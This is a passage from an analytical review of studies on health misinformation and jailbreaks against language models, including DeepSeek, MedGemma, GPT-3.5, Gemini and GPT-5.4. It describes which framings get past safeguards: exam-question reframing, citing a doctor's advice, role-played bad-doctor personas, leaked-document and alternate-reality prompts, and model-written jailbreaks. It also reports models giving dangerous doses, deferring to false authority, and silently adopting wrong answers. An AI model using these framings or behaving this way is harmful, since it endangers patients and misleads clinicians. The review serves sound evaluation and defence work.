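Yang and colleagues found that reasoning models refused more often, both at first and after the jailbreak attempts. The difference was negligible for DeepSeek. R1 refused two more direct requests than V3, and one more after the jailbreak attempts.

In their examples, V3 gave the worse answer on one claim and R1 on another. Asked to support the claim that hard water causes kidney stones, which studies have not established, V3 wrote that the water's minerals raise the calcium in urine and recommended filters. R1 objected that calcium from food does not usually raise the risk. On coffee, V3 replied that one or two cups a day are safe for most people, while R1 argued at length that coffee carries significant risks. The researchers suggest that reasoning can either expose a false premise or build a persuasive case for it.

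Other tests found R1 less safe than V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that it is substantially less safe, and *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports a similar result. DeepSeek's own test, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), found the largest difference. The company used 1,120 sensitive questions in Chinese and English, first alone and then combined at random with prompts from a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates. The jailbreaks raised V3's share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 36.4%, and R1's from 25.2% to 85.9%.

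These results contradict the Peking Union counts less than they seem to. With V3 at 100% and R1 at 98% under the fictional framing, neither model could do visibly worse than the other. DeepSeek's questions were also about crime, discrimination and personal harm rather than medical falsehoods. The health data do show that R1's reasoning didn't protect it against a fictional framing.

### A medical model and its limits

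Buskila (2026), in *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, put every question to the model in every form, which avoided the problems of a sequential design. MedGemma-4B is a small open-weight model that Google trained on medical text and images. Buskila ran it on a single Apple computer, so the prompts reached the model without passing through a platform filter.

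The study measures whether the model produces five kinds of prohibited answer, which Buskila based on Google's stated limits on the model's use: those that give a specific dose, make a definite diagnosis, prescribe a treatment, rule on whether two drugs are safe together, or advise that someone can skip emergency care. It used 50 questions for each kind, built from templates. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a prohibited answer, even if that answer was correct or carried a disclaimer, so the study does not measure false claims.

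It is debatable whether each such answer is a failure of the model. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) sets rules for people who use the models, which are weaker evidence of what Google trained MedGemma to refuse than rules for the model itself would be.

Each question appeared in six forms. The plain question served as the baseline. Two forms added a blunt command to answer, one repeated the question three times, and one presented it as an item from a medical licensing exam. In the sixth, the user attributed unsafe advice to a doctor and asked whether the model agreed. Three answers to each version made 4,500 in total.

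| Form of the question | Judge model | Pattern-matching | Entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |
| Command to answer | 32.1% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Command to ignore what it knows | 32.7% | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| Repeated three times | 37.3% | 16.9% | 4.3% |
| A doctor's supposed advice | 43.7% | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| Exam question | 53.1% | 33.3% | 9.9% |

The columns show attack success rates according to three automatic judges. The first, which Buskila treated as the main judge, was a general language model with written scoring rules. The second was software that looked for fixed patterns, such as a number followed by a dosage unit. The third was a smaller model that estimated whether an answer implied that the assistant had supplied the prohibited content.

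By the main judge's scores, the exam framing added 24 points (95% interval 19 to 29) and the supposed doctor added 15 (8 to 20). The two commands added 3 to 4 points, which could be chance. Based on the majority of the three answers, the exam framing turned 69 of the 250 questions from failures into successes and 2 from successes into failures. If about 71% of the questions failed in their plain form, as the overall rate suggests, the exam framing converted roughly 39% of those failures. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow because they treat the 250 questions as independent, even though many share a template and all 50 questions about drug combinations use only 15 pairs of drugs.

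This matters even when users don't sound like attackers, because medical students ask about exam questions and patients repeat what a doctor told them. Buskila points out that a filter looking for commands to ignore instructions would catch the prompts that hardly worked and miss the two that worked.

### Three judges, three answers

The judges agreed on the label for only 36.1% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 means they always agree.

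Buskila acknowledges that the overall rate depends on the judging method but argues that the ranking of the framings does not. The table supports this only for the exam framing, which ranks first or second in every column. The supposed-doctor framing ranks second with the judge model, first with the entailment model and last with pattern-matching, below the plain question. Buskila warns that pattern-matching handles this framing badly because it can mistake a quotation of the doctor's advice for an endorsement. But that mistake would raise the framing's count, and its count under pattern-matching was low.

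The size of the exam effect also varies with the scoring method. It is 24 points with the judge model, 20 with pattern-matching and 4 with the entailment model. Buskila reports no human labels that could show which figure is most accurate. It is reasonable to conclude that presenting a question as an exam item makes MedGemma more willing to answer, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The topic mattered more than the framing

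| Prohibited answer | Plain | Exam | Supposed doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling on a drug combination | 87% | 91% | 51% |
| Definite diagnosis | 33% | 84% | 59% |
| Specific dose | 17% | 71% | 36% |
| Specific treatment | 5% | 18% | 47% |
| Skipping emergency care | 2% | 1% | 25% |

These rates come from the main judge. The exam framing had its largest effects on diagnoses and doses, which medical exams ask about. It had no effect on answers about emergencies, where only the supposed-doctor framing overcame the model's caution.

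In the first row, an attack counted as a success if the model broke a rule, even if its answer was true. When asked whether a patient can take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, the model correctly replied that this is generally not safe without a doctor's advice. That reply was counted as a success, so the 87% does not measure misinformation.

The scoring may partly explain the fall to 51% under the supposed-doctor framing. For that framing, the judge was instructed to count an answer as compliance only if it endorsed the doctor's unsafe advice or gave it as its own. An answer that said the combination was dangerous could therefore count as a violation for the plain question but not for the doctor version. Buskila's explanation is that asking a model whether it agrees invites it to disagree, and the two explanations may both be true.

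Some of the answers were dangerous as well as prohibited. Under the exam framing, the model gave a warfarin dose for a six-month-old baby, with a daily total several hundred times higher than its own per-kilogram figure would give. When a user said that a doctor had advised staying home after a seizure of more than five minutes, the model said to follow that advice. Such a seizure is an emergency that needs an ambulance, and the model had told users to call one when they asked similar questions plainly.

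Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes the company's own safety tests, which it also ran without filters. The card lists "general medical harms" among the categories tested, but its sentence on results omits them and reports safe performance for child safety, content safety and representational harms. The card also reports minimal policy violations overall. Google has since released MedGemma 1.5, and one small model cannot represent all medical models. *CLINIC* (2025), a broader test of language models for healthcare, found that medical models and small open-weight models resisted jailbreak prompts less well than proprietary ones.

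### A role-play with a bad doctor

Puccio, Castagna and colleagues (2025), in *Towards medical AI misalignment*, tested something closer to disinformation. In January 2025 they asked four models to play a game in the role of a confident medical expert who recommends wrong treatments without admitting they are wrong. They then asked ordinary questions about back pain, acid reflux and a fast heartbeat.

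The published dialogues show that jailbreaking can work. One model recommended an antihistamine, an allergy drug, for back pain. DeepSeek-R1 also suggested a wrong remedy, this time for a fast heartbeat, then told the patient to check with a healthcare provider, which made the advice sound more responsible than it was.

The study cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the dialogues as striking examples, revised the prompt until it worked, and reported no success rates. Each of the three examples shows only three of the four models, and the fourth may have refused or given a less interesting answer. The study also had no direct request for bad advice as a comparison. Puccio and colleagues call the work preliminary, and it is best read as proof that a persona can lead a model to answer a sincere question with wrong advice.

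The person who set up the game also asked the questions, so nobody was deceived. To mislead a real patient, someone would have to set up the game and then give the patient the chatbot.

### Running a model without the platform

A company that operates a chatbot can check its output. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a DeepSeek system that compares each user message with a list of sensitive keywords. If one matches, the system sends the conversation to V3 with 11 safety rules and uses V3's assessment to decide whether to withdraw the answer. One rule covers false or harmful medical advice. Under another, role play and disclaimers don't excuse a violation. With this system on, R1's share of unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts fell from 85.9% to 4.3%.

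A hospital that downloads R1 gets the model without this system. DeepSeek advises developers to build something similar, but they do not have to. But the drop from 86% to 4% probably overstates how much protection against medical falsehoods the hospital loses. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek's own website and still got false or misleading text from V3 and R1 in 99 of 100 cases. A plausible reason is that a message about hard water or coffee, unlike one about weapons, contains no obvious danger words for the keyword list to catch, so V3 would never have reviewed it. The website may also have had a different system, or none yet, since DeepSeek's safety report uses data from April 2025, after the Peking Union test.

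Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's models refused more often through Copilot than through ChatGPT, and attributed this to Microsoft's extra safeguards. That advantage had disappeared by November 2025. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model controls such changes but also has to make them, because fixing a weakness on a company's website does not fix the copies that others have downloaded.

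Anyone who wants to mass-produce false articles can download an open-weight model and doesn't need a hospital's chatbot. In a hospital, the more likely problem is a prompt whose framing gets past the safeguards by accident, as when a patient misremembers a doctor's advice or a trainee pastes in an exam question. Buskila's results are more relevant to such accidents than the Peking Union results, which came from people deliberately asking for falsehoods.

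Language may also matter. Yang and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, while hospitals in China work mainly in Chinese. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* found a considerable gap in safety between the two languages.

Hospitals have published little about how they check for these problems. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025) searched the websites and official social media accounts of China's top 100 hospitals and found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 of them. At least 37 ran on private systems. Hospitals intended 35 of the 58 to help with diagnosis and 6 to educate patients. They mentioned an assessment before launch for 21 and named possible risks for 5. None of the announcements mentioned fake citations. Some hospitals may have run unpublished tests.

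## Jailbreak prompts written by another model

In most of the tests above, researchers wrote the framings by hand. For *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, Hussain, Zhao and Vincent had GPT-3.5 write the framings, which let them compare nine kinds instead of two or three. They also tested whether software could detect the resulting false text.

### How the researchers chose the prompts

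The researchers took three false claims from fact-checking websites. One was that COVID-19 vaccines cause mpox (it is caused by a virus that the vaccines do not contain). Another was that colloidal silver, tiny silver particles in liquid, is safe for babies and for pregnant or breastfeeding women (it has no proven benefit and can permanently discolour the skin). The third was that the COVID-19 pandemic was a hoax (laboratories isolated the virus, which has killed millions of people).

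GPT-3.5 wrote jailbreak prompts in batches, and the researchers tried them on GPT-3.5 in a separate session. They showed it the failures and asked for more until they had 109 prompts that had worked, split almost evenly between the claims. They also told it which kinds of scenario to favour, so the process was only partly automatic.

In the main test, the researchers gave each prompt to each of three models three times, always in a new chat, which produced 981 replies. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the three, was also the judge model, and any explicit misinformation counted as a successful attack. The attack success rate was 89.0% for Llama 3.1-8B, 85.9% for GPT-3.5 and 80.7% for Gemini. The rate varied little by claim, from 83.1% for colloidal silver to 85.1% for the supposed hoax.

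### Keeping only what works

Every prompt in the set had already succeeded on GPT-3.5, so a high success rate on that model was almost guaranteed. The rate was below 100% partly because chatbots vary their answers, so a prompt that usually fails can succeed once.

Suppose *p* is a prompt's chance of working on one try. If researchers keep only the prompts that worked once, the expected success rate of those prompts on the next try is

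*average of p² ÷ average of p*,

where both averages cover all the prompts written, including the discarded ones. For example, if half of the prompts work 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the average is 50%. The prompts that survive one trial are mostly the strong ones, and they work 82% of the time when the researchers try them again. A success rate in the eighties is therefore compatible with an attacking model whose prompts fail half the time. The paper does not give the number of discarded prompts, which would have shown how good GPT-3.5 was at writing them.

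The results for Llama and Gemini are more informative because the researchers did not use those models to select prompts. They show that prompts refined against one model can work on others, including one from a different company whose safeguards the attacker never tested. However, these results still cover only the prompts that were selected.

### What a plain request might have achieved

The study included no direct requests, so its success rates don show how much the jailbreak prompts added. GPT-3.5 may have often complied without them. When Vinay and colleagues used a neutral tone and a plain system instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote disinformation 77% of the time, though their prompts also described an invented character. The jailbreak prompts would have added 9 percentage points if direct requests for these three claims had also worked 77% of the time, and 86 points if direct requests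 had always failed.

*Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models* (2026) did include a baseline. It tested seven models with requests for help with breaches of medical ethics. Direct questions almost never got harmful answers, while a combination of role play, simulated scenarios and several turns of conversation got them 82.1% of the time. Because the techniques were combined, it is impossible to tell which was responsible for the gain of about 80 points.

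The models' age is another reason not to apply the rates to current chatbots. The researchers tested three products available in late 2024, none of which was a dedicated reasoning model. But not all newer models resist framings, as Gemini's results in the November 2025 audit showed.

### Leaked documents, other worlds and emergencies

Hussain and colleagues reported these success rates for five of the nine kinds of framing:

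| Kind of framing | Prompts | Success rate | 95% interval if all replies are independent | 95% interval if each prompt counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed leaked documents and scientific proof | 15 | 94.3% | 89% to 97% | 71% to 99% |
| Alternate realities and identities | 32 | 90.6% | 87% to 93% | 76% to 97% |
| Conspiracies and political control | 5 | 89.0% | 77% to 95% | 45% to 99% |
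| Supposed government reports | 5 | 84.7% | 72% to 92% | 42% to 98% |
| Crisis stories | 6 | 59.3% | 46% to 71% | 25% to 87% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples and rates near 100%. Each prompt produced nine replies, three from each model. Like the repeated claims in the earlier tests, these replies are probably not independent, so the true uncertainty lies between the last two columns.

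The top four framings are too close to rank. Crisis stories, which described health emergencies or gave personal testimonies, probably did worse, but with only six prompts, a couple of badly written ones could account for much of the gap. Hussain and colleagues suggest that models recognise personal anecdotes as unverifiable. Alternatively, an emergency may make the false advice look more dangerous, which would fit the competing-objectives account.

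Leaked documents ranked first, but the 16 prompts that cited supposed experts and peer-reviewed research, the plainest kind of authority framing, ranked fifth or lower. Borrowed authority may therefore not work better than fiction. Perhaps the secrecy of the leaked documents mattered more than their authority. A claim that the authorities have hidden the evidence could also make the model rely less on the accurate information it learned in training.

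The categories overlap too much to settle this. The researchers used software to find words that often occurred together, named the resulting groups, and assigned each prompt to the first group that fitted, though many prompts would have fitted several. For example, the published example of a crisis story is about a supposed medical breakthrough and could just as easily belong under scientific proof. The target models also received an instruction that set the answer in an imagined world and discouraged hedging, so a prompt about leaked documents was also partly a fictional framing.

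Selection also distorts the ranking. If most crisis stories failed on GPT-3.5 and only the best six were kept, the true gap is larger than the table shows. If the researchers discarded many weak prompts about leaked documents, that framing's lead is partly due to selection. The mix of claims matters less because the success rates for the three claims differed by less than two points.

The order also depends on the measure. When the judge rated how fully each reply obeyed the prompt, alternate realities (0.923) scored higher than leaked documents (0.898). Replies to prompts about leaked documents were also the least neutral in tone, so they might convince a careful reader less than a calm, detailed falsehood would. A success rate does not capture that difference.

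Rankings of jailbreak methods often change with the model or test settings. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an automated rewriting method beat the science-fiction method DeepInception by 32 points. After they changed the number of tries and how the rewriting method searched for prompts, the rewriting method trailed by 50 points. In false-news tests by Kaneko and colleagues, the order of five jailbreak methods shifted slightly among smaller models. A method they call system override tended to produce the most harmful articles, whereas Hussain and colleagues found in early trials that phrases telling a model to ignore its instructions mostly led to refusals. The two studies used different prompts and models, and neither result is likely to hold everywhere.

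### A judge that also took the test

Hussain and colleagues chose their judge by having the three target models score 20 replies that a person had already labelled. Gemini's labels for whether a reply contained newly generated misinformation matched the person's on all 20 replies, GPT-3.5's on 19 and Llama's on 10. A perfect score on 20 replies is compatible with an error rate of up to 17%, by the formula used earlier for the audits.

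Gemini then scored both its own replies and its competitors', and its success rate was the lowest. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judge models favour their own output. The study does not report the judge's accuracy separately for each model, so part of Gemini's 5-to-8-point lead could come from the scoring.

A later manual review found that the judge had wrongly counted 18 replies as successes. The researchers report a false positive rate of 1.8%, which is 18 out of all 981 replies. But the judge can only make this mistake on actual failures. It scored about 150 replies as failures, and adding the 18 it missed gives about 170 actual failures, so it counted roughly 11% of them as successes.

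Correcting the 18 mistakes would lower the overall success rate by less than two points, because so few replies were failures. The same judge would distort the results more in a test of a well-protected model. If all the replies were failures, it would still count about 11% of them as successes.

All 18 of these replies repeated the false claim before rejecting it, and seven also included cautious remarks, such as that the matter deserved investigation. Such replies are generally difficult for automatic judges to classify. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels. One of its two test sets contained 330 replies that were not refusals, and people had labelled only 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The judge from a widely used benchmark, JailbreakBench, was 85.5% accurate on this set, but only 64.7% of the replies it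 classified as successful were. The most accurate judge broke each harmful request into smaller questions and scored the answers separately, which kept its false positive rate to 3.9%. Hussain and colleagues instead asked Gemini for a single overall verdict on whether a reply contained misinformation.

### Comparing the prompts with ordinary messages

A filter could block jailbreak prompts before a model answers them if they are worded differently enough from ordinary questions. Hussain and colleagues looked for differences by comparing 96 of their jailbreak prompts with 96 messages from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT.

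The jailbreak prompts were much shorter than the WildChat messages, averaging 938 in length compared with 2,556. They contained about a ninth as much punctuation and were slightly easier to read. They tended to demand agreement or confirmation and often mentioned citations and experts, while the WildChat messages more often asked for help and covered a wider range of subjects.

The researchers list vocabulary diversity among the strong signals for a filter. They measured it as

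*type-token ratio = different words ÷ total words*,

which averaged 0.81 for the jailbreak prompts and 0.64 for the WildChat messages. They suggest that the attackers' prompts may use more academic language. A simpler explanation is length, since common words repeat more often in a longer text and so lower its ratio. A patient's one-line question can easily score 1.0, which would make it look more suspicious than the average jailbreak prompt.

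The demands for confirmation may also be weak evidence about attackers in general. The researchers told GPT-3.5 to write prompts that would make a model verify the claims, so the prompts contained words like "verify" and "confirm". A mother who asks a chatbot to confirm that a medicine is safe to take while breastfeeding would use the same words.

The comparison messages were not all health questions either. The researchers found them by searching for terms such as "covid-19", and typical phrases in the results included "music preferences" and "supply chains". Some of these users were probably writing essays about the pandemic. A better comparison would have used honest questions about vaccines and colloidal silver, also written by GPT-3.5. A filter that could separate those from the jailbreak prompts would have learned something about intent, not just how GPT-3.5 writes or what people discuss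 with ChatGPT.

### Finding false claims on Reddit

Hussain and colleagues also tested Gemini on 2,476 Reddit posts, most from forums about particular diseases. It flagged 160 as misinformation. A person checked 200 of its labels and agreed with 191 (95.5%).

This is less impressive than it sounds because few of the posts were false, and a program that called every post accurate would have scored about 90%. Gemini missed four false posts among the 200, which may have been about a fifth of the false posts in that sample. The researchers reviewed all 160 flagged posts and found that 20 (12.5%) were not misinformation. Some were jokes, and others described a personal experience with a medicine without making a general claim. In these cases, as in the replies that repeated a false claim to reject it, Gemini seems to have responded more to what was mentioned in a text than to what was asserted.

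Newer models still wrongly flag many posts as misinformation. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on Reddit posts about cancer. Two cancer care specialists labelled the posts, and an oncologist settled their disagreements. The models that the researchers selected caught 98% of the misinformation. But the test set began with 200 posts that several models, including GPT-5.4, had agreed were misinformation and 200 that they had agreed were not. The specialists confirmed misinformation in only 161 of the 400, so the models had wrongly flagged at least 39 of the first 200. Choosing posts on which the models agreed also left out many of the hardest cases.

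False positives matter more when misinformation is rare. Suppose 1.3% of posts are false, and a detector catches 98% of those but also flags 10% of accurate posts. Only about 11% of the posts it flags will be false. Pessianzadeh and colleagues reduced this problem by counting a post only when more than one model flagged it, which left 1,730 of about 134,000 posts.

### Falsity or style

The highest detection scores came from much simpler programs. Hussain and colleagues trained four standard classifiers, which look only at how often words and short phrases occur, on three tasks. These are the best average accuracies from repeated tests on held-out text:

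| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak output or accurate Reddit posts | 99.3% |
| Jailbreak output or Reddit misinformation | 99.0% |
| Reddit misinformation or accurate Reddit posts | 86.5% |

In the second task, the text in both groups was supposed to be false, so a classifier could not use truth to tell them apart. The classifier still reached 99.0%, so jailbreak output must differ from Reddit posts in ways unrelated to truth. A classifier could use the same differences to do the first task without learning anything about medicine.

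A classifier could use many differences between the jailbreak replies and the Reddit posts. The replies covered only three claims, while many of the posts were about thyroid disease, arthritis or other conditions, so "colloidal silver" alone would identify many of the replies. The extra instruction also asked for one authoritative paragraph, a format that few Reddit users write in. Each prompt had produced up to nine successful replies, so if the researchers divided the replies at random, the classifier was tested on near-copies of replies it had trained on.

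The third task comes closest to detecting falsity, but its data also have a problem. Most of the Reddit misinformation (631 of 791 posts) came from an existing collection. An appendix listing the forums that contributed most to that collection attributes 305 posts to three named gpt35, gpt4 and vicuna. These look like the names of language models, which would mean that machines wrote more than a third of the supposed Reddit misinformation. Another 52 posts came from a forum for uplifting news, which is an unlikely source of so many false health claims. The 86.5% may therefore partly reflect the difference between human and machine writing, or between headlines and conversation.

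If machines did write those 305 posts, a general machine style alone cannot explain the 99.0%, because both groups in the second task contained machine-written text. Topic and format are then the likelier explanations.

Researchers knew about this kind of problem before ChatGPT. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) examined whether writing style can reveal falsehoods in machine-written text, where true and false articles may look similar. According to *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), Potthast and colleagues found in 2018 that style separated extremely partisan news from mainstream news fairly well (a score of 0.78 out of 1) but fake news from real news poorly (0.46).

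In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how badly a style shortcut can mislead a detector. They used a language model to rewrite news and social media posts without changing whether they were true, then made the link between rewriting and falsity different in the training and test data. The average accuracy of one trained detector, DeBERTa, fell from 80.2% to 11.2%. A score that low means the detector had learned to judge truth by whether a text had been rewritten, which gave the wrong answer for most of the test texts. Two language models that judged the same texts without this training lost only 1 to 4 points, but started at just 54% and 59%.

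A test needs true and false text from both people and machines to separate the effect of truth from the effect of style. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) used all four groups and found that detectors were generally better at catching fake news written by machines than by people, even when trained only on human writing. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that detectors also tended to label truthful machine-written text as fake, so the first result may not mean that detectors can tell when jailbreak output is false.

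Hussain and colleagues had no separate group of accurate machine-written text, but their data included some material for one. The judge found no successful jailbreak in about 150 of the 981 replies. Many of these replies rejected or questioned the false claims, and they came from the same models, three topics and prompts as the others. If the classifiers also labelled these replies as jailbreak output, a website using the classifiers would remove a chatbot's warning about colloidal silver along with the advertisement for it.

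## False claims inside documents that look authoritative

In most of the tests so far, the user wanted false text. A nurse who pastes in a discharge note with one wrong line and asks for a summary hasn't asked for anything false, so there is no refusal to bypass, and the model has to detect the error.

Here, the user wants help with a document that contains a false claim. Some jailbreak prompts instead cite supposed leaked documents to get a model to write a false article. This case also differs from prompt injection, because the false claim doesn't include instructions.

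Tests of this kind therefore measure a different rate from the disinformation rate:

*acceptance rate = false claims that the model treats as true ÷ false claims that it receives.*

### Cold milk in a discharge note

Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai ran the largest test of whether language models accept false health claims, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. For the test, physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes, selected 140 health myths from online forums, and validated 300 short patient cases that contained misinformation. The false line in one note recommended cold milk for a patient bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, but milk does not treat the bleeding, which needs medical care.

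According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers presented each item once in neutral wording and ten times with a logical fallacy. They recorded whether the model accepted the claim and whether it spotted the fallacy. Most accounts report 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, but Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports nine models and more than a million prompts, perhaps from an earlier stage of the work.

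With neutral wording, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that they accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes and 8.9% of the Reddit myths, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of material. If the models accepted false claims in the physician-written cases about as often as they accepted the Reddit myths, discharge notes made up roughly 62% of the neutral prompts, since (32 − 8.9) ÷ (46.1 − 8.9) ≈ 0.62.

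Most of the fallacies made the models less likely to accept a claim. When the researchers added that many people supported a claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points, to about 12%. Only a slippery-slope argument and an appeal to authority raised acceptance overall. The slippery-slope argument warned of serious medical consequences for anyone who ignored the claim. In the appeal to authority, an experienced senior clinician supposedly confirmed the claim, and summaries of the study put the effect at just 2.9 points. Neither fallacy made much difference on the Reddit myths.

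An appeal to popularity may have backfired because it sounds like an advertisement or a chain message, and models' training data contains many corrections of both. A fallacy also draws attention to the claim it supports, whereas in the neutral version of a discharge note, the false recommendation was one line among many true ones.

### What the 46% can show

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The 37-point gap between discharge notes and Reddit is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the claims also differed. Forum myths are often famous and widely debunked. A physician made up the advice in each discharge note for the experiment, so the models could not have read a correction of that exact advice. Some of the invented advice was also fairly mild, like the milk. A better test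 would put the same false claim in both a discharge note and a Reddit post.

But even the neutral prompt asked the models to look for medically incorrect or fabricated information. A nurse who only wants a summary gives no such hint, so in ordinary use the models could accept false claims more than 46% of the time.

GPT-4o did best, accepting 10.6% of the false statements, while several models, including the small Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted more than 60%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. Dennstädt points out that this makes it hardly usable. A Lancet commentary, reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, notes that the medical models did consistently worse than the general ones. Size may explain part of the difference, because medical models are often small. Models with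 fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% of the claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted under 25%.

### Who supports the claim

To isolate the effect of authority, a test has to keep the claim fixed and change only who endorses it. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, did this with 11 models and multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, they added one line in which someone endorsed an answer without giving a reason. In medicine, the endorser ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

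A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical exam questions correctly when no one endorsed an answer. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and by 35.6 points when a physician did. The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident in its answers.

This deference can be reasonable. A correct endorsement from the physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points, so the model benefits from the physician's opinion if the physician is right more than about 48% of the time (35.6 ÷ 73.7). Real physicians presumably do better than that on such questions, but the model cannot check whether the opinion came from a real physician.

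Other results in the study are harder to interpret. On a second set of medical questions, Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy rose by 21 points after a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, which makes no sense as an effect of authority. The researchers read each answer from the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, which may have made some baselines too low.

Mammen and colleagues also measured how activations differed between answers written in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student, with no job titles in the text. Subtracting this difference made a model less likely to follow a misleading expert. Expert style and expert rank may therefore have a similar effect inside a model, which would help explain why formal clinical prose could make a model more likely to accept a claim that no one vouches for. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*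 uses the term "clinical language shielding" for the use of medical language to make false claims credible, and argues that it also misleads human readers.

### Assertions and invented evidence

False documents usually include some support for their claims. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) tested whether that support matters by adding one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence was either a fabricated clinical claim that favoured a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. The table shows how often each model then chose the wrong option.

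| Model | After fabricated evidence | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The assertion worked better on every model, perhaps because a model can examine and reject evidence. This also seemed to happen when users challenged answers in the experiments by Ping and colleagues.

The supposed source mattered even more. When the added sentence attributed the claim to an authority, GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often than it did without the sentence. The increase was 53 points when the claim had no particular source and 4 points when it came from a patient. Each question had only one kind of source, so these figures compare different questions, but that would hardly explain the 67-point gap between authorities and patients. A model that gives patients' claims this little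 weight may also ignore some that are correct.

Doctors who read the answers would often have no way to tell what had happened. In a subset of the questions with no particular source, 87% of GPT-5.4's answers did not mention the assertion, and 61% of those answers had adopted the wrong option. A judge model looking for such cases caught 78% of them when it could read an open model's full reasoning and had guidance on what to look for. It never caught more than 32% from final answers alone.

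Models can accept false claims even when they can see the relevant image. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review, describes a test in which users pressed models to change correct answers about medical images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave in 46% of the time and GPT-4.1 gave in 59% of the time. Posing as a senior physician was the most effective tactic.

These effects are far larger than the 2.9 points in the Lancet study, probably partly because the tasks differ. Models in that study had been told to look for false information, so they were already checking when they read an endorsement, whereas models given an exam question have to produce an answer, and the endorsement supplies one.

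### Tests and symptoms that do not exist

In an earlier study by the Mount Sinai group, published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, physicians designed 300 patient cases, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test that no model could have learned about. BlackDoctor's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by False Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign".

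The researchers counted a failure whenever a model treated the invented detail as real, and a pass if it expressed doubt or left the detail out. They then repeated the test with a one-line warning that the input might contain inaccuracies.

Without the warning, the six models failed 66% of the time on average. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) gives a range of 50% to 82.7% but reports individual rates for only two models. The worst, a distilled version of DeepSeek, failed more than 80% of the time. The best, GPT-4o, failed 53% of the time, so the 50% figure presumably comes from a subset of the cases. Lowering the temperature made little difference, which suggests that the failures were not mostly random.

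| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 (later test) | 65% | 7.67% |

The warning cut the average error rate by a third and GPT-4o's by more than half, though Klang describes it as cutting errors nearly in half in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

The GPT-5 figures come from *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 adopted the invented detail more often than GPT-4o by default, but it responded much more strongly to the warning. If each default rate is based on 300 cases, the 12-point gap has a 95% interval of about 4 to 20 points, so GPT-5 probably was worse. Better instruction-following could explain both results, because it would make a model more likely to work with whatever details the user supplies and also to be sceptical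 when told to be.

Neither test measured acceptance in cases without an invented term, because there would have been nothing to accept. Real but very rare diseases would be a more useful control, because a warned model might start to doubt those too, to the detriment of a doctor whose patient has one. Leaving a detail out also counted as a pass, though a patient could suffer if a model ignored a genuine symptom.

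A warning is more practical here than it was for the false drug letters, because a doctor who wants an accurate summary has no reason to remove it. Reminders also help when the danger is an unsafe instruction rather than a false fact. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a later Mount Sinai-led study in which 20 open-weight models chose between safe and potentially harmful actions in 601 cases. Reminders to verify or escalate a dangerous request cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. This 39% relative reduction is close to the average relative reduction in the study of invented terms.

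### A false article among the search results

Many chatbots search the web or a private document collection, then write a reply from what they find. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, should reduce errors, but it also exposes them to false documents. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a search returns a false document.

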